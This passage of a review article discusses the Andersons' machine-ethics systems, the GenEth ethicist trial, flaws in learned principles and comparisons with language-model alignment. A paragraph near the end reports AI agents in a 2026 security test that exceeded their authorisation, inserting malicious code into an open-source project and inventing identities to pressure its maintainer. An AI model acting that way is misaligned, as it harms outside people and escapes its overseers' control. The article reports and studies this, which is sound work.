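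The robot could only remind the patient again, choose when to do so, accept the refusal or notify the overseer. The scene in which a robot shares out the television remote was hypothetical, as was the "typical day" that Anderson and Anderson describe, in which EthEl charges its battery, makes rounds of a care home and fetches a nurse for a resident in distress. They called their results preliminary and said that a robot with this wider range of behaviour would need a more complicated principle. The demonstration showed that a learned rule can control a physical robot's decisions, but it did not test whether patients benefited.

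### Choosing every action by the principle

The Andersons named their general approach case-supported principle-based behaviour. A system decides what to do next by ranking its possible actions with a learned principle, and it can justify its choice by citing the principle and the cases it was learned from. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) contrast this with the usual practice of blocking unacceptable actions in advance. Blocking can stop a robot from hurting a distressed resident, but behaving well also includes helping people, for example by going to find a nurse, and blocking cannot make the robot do that.

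They also argue that even the most basic choices have an ethical side. A robot that stays awake when it could sleep uses energy and shortens its working life. Michael Anderson said in the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values?* that "you are always in an ethical situation," giving the example of a robot that wastes its battery when it could be charging to help someone later.

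The approach makes the robot depend heavily on its duty values, because an error in the ranking can affect anything it does. An error in a veto matters only when the robot is considering something close to what is forbidden. The ranking also covers only the actions that the designers list as ethically significant. The robot carries out its chosen action through smaller steps, which it does not check against the principle. These steps would include its tone of voice and whether it mentions medication in front of guests, unless the designers listed them separately. The household robot in the demonstration video that the Andersons criticised went wrong partly in such details.

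### The value-driven agent

The Andersons built the fuller system with Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. They call it a value-driven agent, and it chooses an action in three steps:

1. Sensor readings and information from the overseer make each of ten perceptions true or false.
2. A decision tree takes the perceptions and gives every action a value for every duty. The result is a table called the action matrix.
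3. The principle compares the actions in pairs and sorts them, and the robot performs the first on the list.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes the whole system. The robot's perceptions are low battery, fully charged, time for a medication reminder, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned, and ignored warning. It has six possible actions: charge its battery, remind the patient, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify the overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task. Its seven duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for use, minimise harm, maximise good, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. The principle has ten clauses.

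In their main example, the robot is fully charged, the medication is due, and the patient has heard the reminder and refused. The decision tree produces the values below. Non-interaction and immobility are 0 for every action, so the table omits them.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
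| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The actions appear in the order the principle ranks them. Warning and notifying differ only in autonomy, which a warning violates by 1 and a notification by 2. Clause 5 accepts an action that is no worse than the alternative on any duty except readiness, where it may be worse by at most 1. It therefore ranks warning above notifying, and no clause ranks notifying above warning.

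Warning beats seeking a task for a different reason. Its differentials are +2 for harm, +1 for readiness, −2 for good and −1 for autonomy. Clause 7 requires an advantage of at least 1 in minimising harm and no disadvantage in preventing immobility. It allows a loss of up to 1 in commitments, up to 2 in good, and any amount in readiness or autonomy. One unit of harm prevention can therefore outweigh the largest possible loss of autonomy, whereas in MedEthEx a fully autonomous refusal always prevailed. That may be reasonable for a robot that can only remind, warn and report, but it would be a poor rule for one that could physically restrain somebody.

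In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz give another situation, in which reminding is the only action that honours a commitment, so it scores +1 on that duty and every other action scores −1. Reminding ranks first, even though charging scores 2 higher on readiness and seeking a task scores 2 higher on the patient's good. Clause 8 accounts for each comparison, because it gives priority to commitments as long as the action does no worse on harm or immobility.

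In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report that the agent has run both in simulation and on a physical robot. Berenz's control software kept an up-to-date estimate of the robot's surroundings and supplied a library of behaviours that the robot could interrupt when a more urgent action moved to the top of the list. In one version, the ethical decision procedure ran about ten times a second.

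### Getting the agent to explain itself

The Andersons wanted explicit principles largely so that machines could justify what they do, but the value-driven agent could not at first explain its choices. Liao and colleagues attribute this to its knowledge being implicit in the decision tree, the duty values and the clauses. They made that knowledge explicit with formal argumentation, which represents reasoning as a set of arguments, some of which attack others.

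Each action that satisfies at least one duty has an argument in its favour. When a clause ranks one action above another, the clause and the better action's duty values together form an argument against the worse action. An action is justified if no argument attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat every attack.

In the refused-medication example, reminding and engaging are eliminated because they satisfy no duty. The four remaining actions produce six attacks, none against warning, so warning is justified. Charging is rejected because clause 7 ranks warning above it. The explanation is that preventing some harm, even with some loss of autonomy, is preferable to improving the robot's readiness. It omits the patient's good because both actions violate that duty equally.

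These explanations use the same clauses and duty values that determined the choice, so they give the actual basis for it. However, they do not cite the training cases, because Liao and colleagues left the link between principle and cases to future work. They also do not cover the decision tree, so a patient who asks why a warning counts as +1 for minimising harm gets no answer.

Liao and colleagues also extend the method to contradictory perceptions, which the original agent would have accepted as facts. Suppose the sensors report that the battery is low, fully charged and behaving abnormally. A low reading rules out a full charge, but a full reading rules out a low charge only if the battery is normal, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. Even then, it warns the patient before it charges, because clause 7 puts harm first. Liao and colleagues illustrate both methods with worked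 examples and do not report running either method on a robot.

### Where the duty values come from

The robot's ranking of actions depends on both the principle, which comes from cases on which ethicists agree, and the decision tree, which comes from examples supplied by the project's own ethicist. If the tree gave notifying a value of −1 for autonomy instead of −2, notifying would tie with warning, and the robot could report a patient without any warning. Agreement about the principle would not prevent this, because the principle only compares the values the tree assigns.

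The true-or-false perceptions are also coarser than EthEl's inputs, in which a doctor stated how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. None of the ten perceptions includes this information, so the published tree would assign the same values whether the patient refused a vitamin or insulin.

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objects that the Andersons' rules stay rigid once learned and ignore what the individual patient values. In one of her examples, a patient has not moved for a while. Someone afraid of falling ill alone might welcome a robot that intervenes, while someone who prizes independence might find it annoying. She proposes a robot that first asks its user to choose between options in a range of scenarios, builds a profile of the user's values from the answers, and keeps adjusting it. The value-driven agent could do part of this by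 letting the autonomy value of "engage" vary by patient. But someone would have to decide how far a patient's preferences may change the values, particularly those for harm.

### When the ranking is inconsistent

Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation over actions, meaning that if *a* ranks at least as high as *b*, and *b* at least as high as *c*, then *a* ranks at least as high as *c*. Sorting relies on transitivity because a sorting routine does not normally compare every pair. A calculation that is not in the Andersons' papers shows that rules made of lower bounds do not guarantee transitivity.

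This example uses the five-clause principle for assisted driving and three actions with these duty values, in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm: *a* = (0, −1, −1, 0, 0), *b* = (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and *c* = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0).

| Comparison | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Passes clause 2 |
| *b* against *c* | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Passes clause 1 |
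| *a* against *c* | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Fails every clause |

The first two comparisons also pass in reverse, so *a* ties with *b* and *b* ties with *c*, yet *c* beats *a*. A routine that compared only neighbours in the list *a*, *b*, *c* would leave the order unchanged and choose *a*, even though *c* is better than *a* on three duties and equal on the other two.

Comparing every pair would avoid that mistake, but the eldercare principle permits a worse one, a cycle in which each action loses to another and none is best. Suppose three actions differ only in readiness and in good to the patient: *x* = (+2, −1), *y* = (0, 0) and *z* = (−2, +1). Clause 4 lets a gain in good outweigh a loss of up to 3 in readiness, so *y* beats *x* and *z* beats *y*. The gap in readiness between *x* and *z* is 4. That is too large for clause 4 but large enough for clause 9, which favours readiness, so *x*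 beats *z*.

The refused-medication example has no cycle, since all fifteen pairs of its six actions fit a single order. A cycle could arise in other situations, and it would affect the explanations too. Liao and colleagues prove that an action can come first in the ranking exactly when their arguments justify it, but the proof assumes that the first action on the list is preferable to all the others. A robot that compared every pair could at least detect a cycle and refer the choice to a person.

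## Testing the principles, and the objections to the method

The Andersons check a learned principle with the Ethical Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a version in which the questions are about morality and the machine has to pass for an ordinary person. In the Andersons' version, an ethicist and the machine choose between the same actions in the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its choices match the ethicist's, without having to imitate a person.

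Anderson and Anderson credit the earlier proposal as their inspiration, but they use ethicists to hold the principle to the highest standard. Michael Anderson defended this reliance on ethicists in the 2021 interview with him and his colleagues. He said that most people decide ethical questions by intuition, which makes their decisions partial and inconsistent, and that they overlook many of the factors involved. A machine that passed for an ordinary person might share those faults. Counting matches also lets researchers see whether a revised principle does better than the last one, although the Andersons set no pass mark.

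### The GenEth trial

In 2014 Anderson and Anderson reported a test of principles that GenEth had learned in four domains: medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists, including the project's own, each answered 28 multiple-choice questions.

| Ethicist | Answers matching GenEth | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project's ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Two outside ethicists, each | 25 of 28 | 89% |
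| Another outside ethicist | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Another outside ethicist | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| **All five** | **123 of 140** | **88%** |
| **The four outside ethicists** | **95 of 112** | **85%** |

Each dilemma offers two actions, so guessing would match about half the answers. The result is well above that, but 17 of the questions, about 60%, were training cases. GenEth always reproduces its training verdicts, so those questions tested whether other ethicists accept the verdicts. This is a useful check because the method depends on agreed cases, but only the other 11 questions tested whether the principles extend to new cases. In one of these, a driver mildly exceeds the speed limit, whereas the driver in the training case greatly exceeds it. The driving principle's fourth clause requires a speed-limit differential of only 1, so the car would take control even for a slight offence.

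Results from METHAD, a later medical adviser, suggest how much including training cases in a test can raise the rate of agreement. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) scored METHAD separately on cases it had learned from and on new cases. It agreed with textbook solutions and the team's ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the new ones. With training and new cases in the same proportions as in the GenEth trial, its average would be about 85%. GenEth's score on new cases may be higher or lower than METHAD's, since the methods and the cases differ.

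Anderson and Anderson also point out that a majority of the five ethicists sided with GenEth on every question. All five did so on 17 of the 28 questions. The other 11 drew 17 dissenting answers, with no more than two on any question, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on the six questions with two dissenters, and GenEth had a majority among them on the other 22.

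The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that this domain is ethically sensitive, so people are less likely to use an autonomous system in it. But the team had chosen this same dilemma for MedEthEx, partly because biomedical ethicists tend to agree, and the rule learned from it later controlled EthEl. In the 2021 interview, Susan Leigh Anderson still described refused treatment as a type of dilemma in which the ethics is clear.

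Anderson and Anderson expect better results if they reword the questions to emphasize the ethical features more. Rewording would probably raise the score, but it would also make the test easier in one respect, because an ethicist who reads a description built around the program's features is less likely to notice a feature that the program lacks.

### Acting only where ethicists agree

The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They think this still leaves machines plenty to do, because people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat them than on how they ought to treat each other. This may be because a machine built to serve people has no competing claims of its own. The GenEth trial weakly supports the claim that people agree more about machines. Its most disputed domain concerned how a health worker should treat a patient, while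 the other three suit autonomous machines better. But with only four domains, the difference could have other causes.

Relativists object that no action is simply correct, because value judgments hold only relative to a society or an individual. Anderson and Anderson answer that ethicists agree on the relevant features and the right action in many particular cases. This agreement does not refute relativism, since ethicists may agree because they come from similar societies. But it may be enough for the Andersons' practical purpose. A relativist could accept a principle for a care-home robot in a society that shares the judgments it is based on, and object only when a manufacturer exports the robot to one that does not share them.

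It is less clear how a robot could avoid disputed decisions. The philosophers who interviewed the Andersons asked how a machine would recognise that a situation needs ethical analysis. Susan Leigh Anderson replied that it never has to, because every action, however trivial, falls under its principle. But then waiting is also an action the robot must rank, so it cannot avoid a disputed choice by doing nothing. Michael Anderson suggested that when duties are almost evenly balanced, the machine can pick either action once time is up. He recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." This works for near-ties, but ethicists can also disagree because each side thinks the other is badly wrong.

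The designers therefore have to apply the consensus rule in advance, when they decide where to use a machine, but even a well-chosen domain can contain disputed cases. Anderson and Anderson mention that designers could give each clause a degree of certainty based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. A robot could then refer a decision to a person when the relevant clause had only narrow support.

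### Who counts as an expert?

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, object that MedEthEx needs a definite verdict on every training case and so cannot learn from two trainers who disagree. In their view, it only approximates what its own trainer would advise, while medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and entire theories. The 85% agreement from outside ethicists suggests that GenEth's principles reflect more than one person's opinions. But someone still has to choose the ethicists, and Schuster and Kilov doubt that anyone can reliably identify the experts. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, but ethics has no equivalent test. *Limitations of Computational Morality* makes the related point that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that a machine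 can have it.

Michael Anderson thinks people underrate ethicists because everyone makes ethical decisions daily. In the interview with him and his colleagues, he argued that people who have spent their careers on ethics are likely to understand it better, as in any other discipline. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Schuster and Kilov quote, similarly argues that someone who knows the concepts and arguments and has time to think should reach sound conclusions more often.

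This is a fair case for consulting ethicists, but it doesn't help when they disagree, as the Andersons concede with their consensus rule. The rule also doesn't protect against a mistake that ethicists share. A program trained on their verdicts would learn the mistake, and its mistaken answers would count as successes in the Ethical Turing Test.

### Bringing in public opinion

For years the Andersons wanted only applied ethicists to supply the verdicts, and they opposed autonomous machines wherever lives were at stake. Susan Leigh Anderson changed her mind about driverless cars after discussions with Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine experiment. The experiment asked people around the world what a car with failed brakes should do, for example whether to hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, social status and whether the pedestrians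 were crossing legally.

In 2020 Awad, the Andersons and Beishui Liao published an approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion. Policymakers would give the public short scenarios in which values conflict, and a learning program would extract principles from the answers. The method is close to GenEth's, except that the program learns from the public instead of from ethicists.

Susan Leigh Anderson starts from the duty to cause the least harm, which she regards as universally accepted. She thinks driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers, who are often tired, distracted or impaired. But a death in Arizona had turned many people against the cars. She argues that if the public helped decide what a car does when somebody must die, and each society's majority view became the rule, people might accept the cars and fewer would die overall. She sees no conflict between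 this proposal and her belief that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, because humans would set the rules. She also expects later majorities to revise the rules, as they revise laws.

She argues for consulting the public because it would save lives, so her argument does not depend on the majority being right. That matters because majorities can share a prejudice. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that glorifies youth and so thinks it right to endanger old people to protect the young. A system trained on that society's answers would reproduce the bias, and an old person who objected would have no good moral reason to accept its decisions.

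Schuster and Kilov also deny that collecting judgments this way amounts to a democratic decision. In a referendum, people debate a stated policy and then vote on it, whereas participants in an exercise like the Moral Machine do not know what policy their answers will produce. Learning a short principle partly meets this objection, because people could read, debate and vote on the principle before any car followed it. Much of the legitimacy would then come from the vote, and the survey would mainly be a way to draft the proposal.

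### Narrow domains and more capable machines

Meier and colleagues call MedEthEx pioneering but note that it never got beyond an early prototype and covered only one type of dilemma. Clinical ethics committees also deal with abortion, consent by minors, futile treatment and the withdrawal of life support. They argue that logical rules are poorly suited to such variety, because the rules allow only true and false while clinical discussions need finer distinctions, and because covering every interaction between factors would take a very long list of convoluted rules.

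METHAD uses a network of weighted connections, with weights learned from 69 cases. It takes as input the answers to twenty questions about each patient, such as how likely a treatment is to improve quality of life, and gives a recommendation between 0 (strongly against treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). The network handled most cases well, but when competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, its scores for treating them against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Pontier and Hoorn's weighted sum had the same fault, letting large medical benefits outweigh a fully autonomous refusal. The METHAD team reduced the error by adding training cases in which autonomy is decisive. MedEthEx has an explicit clause for such refusals, which gives it an advantage on the one dilemma it covers.

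The Andersons deliberately accepted a narrow scope. Susan Leigh Anderson said in 2021 that, for the foreseeable future, machines would work in particular domains, each with a limited number of relevant features. That is still a reasonable expectation for a medication robot, but it has not held for AI in general, since people now bring all kinds of ethical problems to the same language model.

Other critics question the aim of building moral machines. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the usual reasons for doing so fail, and that the fear of harmful machines is a reason to make them safe, which doesn't require moral reasoning. The Andersons want a robot to help people as well as avoid harming them, but a designer can program helpful behaviour too, so the disagreement is about how many situations the designer can foresee.

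Safety researchers doubt that machine ethics would be enough for very capable AI. Roman Yampolskiy called it the wrong approach in the title of a 2013 paper and recommended safety engineering instead. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm argued that a machine far more powerful than people could produce results that almost everyone would hate by following a moral theory, because no simple theory captures what people value. Miles Brundage concluded that even successful work on machine ethics could not guarantee good outcomes.

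The learned principles show why this is a serious concern. The first clause of the driving principle makes any action preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative, whatever harm results. This seldom matters when the car chooses between two ordinary actions. A machine that searched thousands of possible actions would be much more likely to find one that satisfies a clause in a way the ethicists never considered.

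The Andersons deliberately kept to immediate, practical problems. But Michael Anderson told his interviewers that if superintelligence arrives, people who have given little thought to how it should treat them will probably have little say in how it does. This is a good reason to start thinking early, but it does not show that principles learned from a handful of cases would control such a machine.

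### Comparison with the alignment of language models

Developers of language models also use human judgments of particular cases to shape behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the first. In constitutional AI, developers write principles that a model uses to criticise and compare answers, replacing much of the human feedback. The Andersons derive their principle from the cases and have the machine consult it at every choice, whereas training spreads the influence of the judgments or principles across a language model's billions of numerical parameters.

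Schuster and Kilov think these methods have the same trouble with disagreement as the earlier ones. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) found in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* that models from eight companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, gave broadly similar ethical judgments that emphasized fairness and avoiding harm. This agreement resembles the consensus the Andersons look for among ethicists, but is weaker evidence because the models probably learned from much of the same text.

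In 2021 Michael Anderson expected little from deep learning in ethics because it needs a lot of data, and data on ethical judgments is scarce. Language models have largely solved this problem by learning from general text. In *Meet your new medical ethicist*, the medical ethicist Sokol (2025) calls ChatGPT a credible ethics adviser for doctors, though he recommends a second opinion from a human on important matters.

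Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They used twenty dilemmas from the column, all published after the model's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. Readers who did not know the source rated the two sets of advice about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they preferred the model's advice 57% of the time. Eleven academics and clergy from the expert panel also made these choices and preferred the model's advice 55.5% of the time, but they were too few to establish a preference.

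These readers judged how useful the advice was, and advice can seem useful for reasons unrelated to ethics. The Ethical Turing Test instead counts matching verdicts. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) adapted the test Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed and ran it with 299 American adults. The participants rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates, although they could often tell which came from the machine. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to writing style.

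Agreement can also depend on how it is measured. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two older models' ratings of 60 situations correlated strongly with those of 940 people but differed clearly on 52 of the situations. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that small models trained on moral judgments did well mainly on new situations that resembled the training examples. GenEth avoids that difficulty because an ethicist first reduces each situation to its relevant features, which language models have to do for themselves.

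Michael Anderson's other doubt, that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a black box, has held up better. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, considers MedEthEx easy to inspect but too rigid for real moral problems. He also warns that a language model's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its answer. Since that process is hidden, he proposes judging such models by their behaviour and by whether their reasons make sense to people. The Andersons would also require the principle a machine cites to be the one that determined its choice.

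These studies tested models' answers to moral questions, which may differ from their actions. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, took unauthorised actions. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, neither of which was commercially available in the configuration tested. The Institute, quoted by Willison (2026), counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, with no known harm.

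A model could label such an attack harmful when asked and still carry it out, so testing only its judgments would miss the danger.

The value-driven agent leaves less room for such a gap, because it would use the same ranking to answer an ethicist's question and to choose the robot's next action. Its behavior still depends on what it perceives, the duty values it assigns, and the smaller steps it takes to carry out an action. The GenEth trial tested none of these, because the ethicists and the program only judged dilemmas that somebody had already described.
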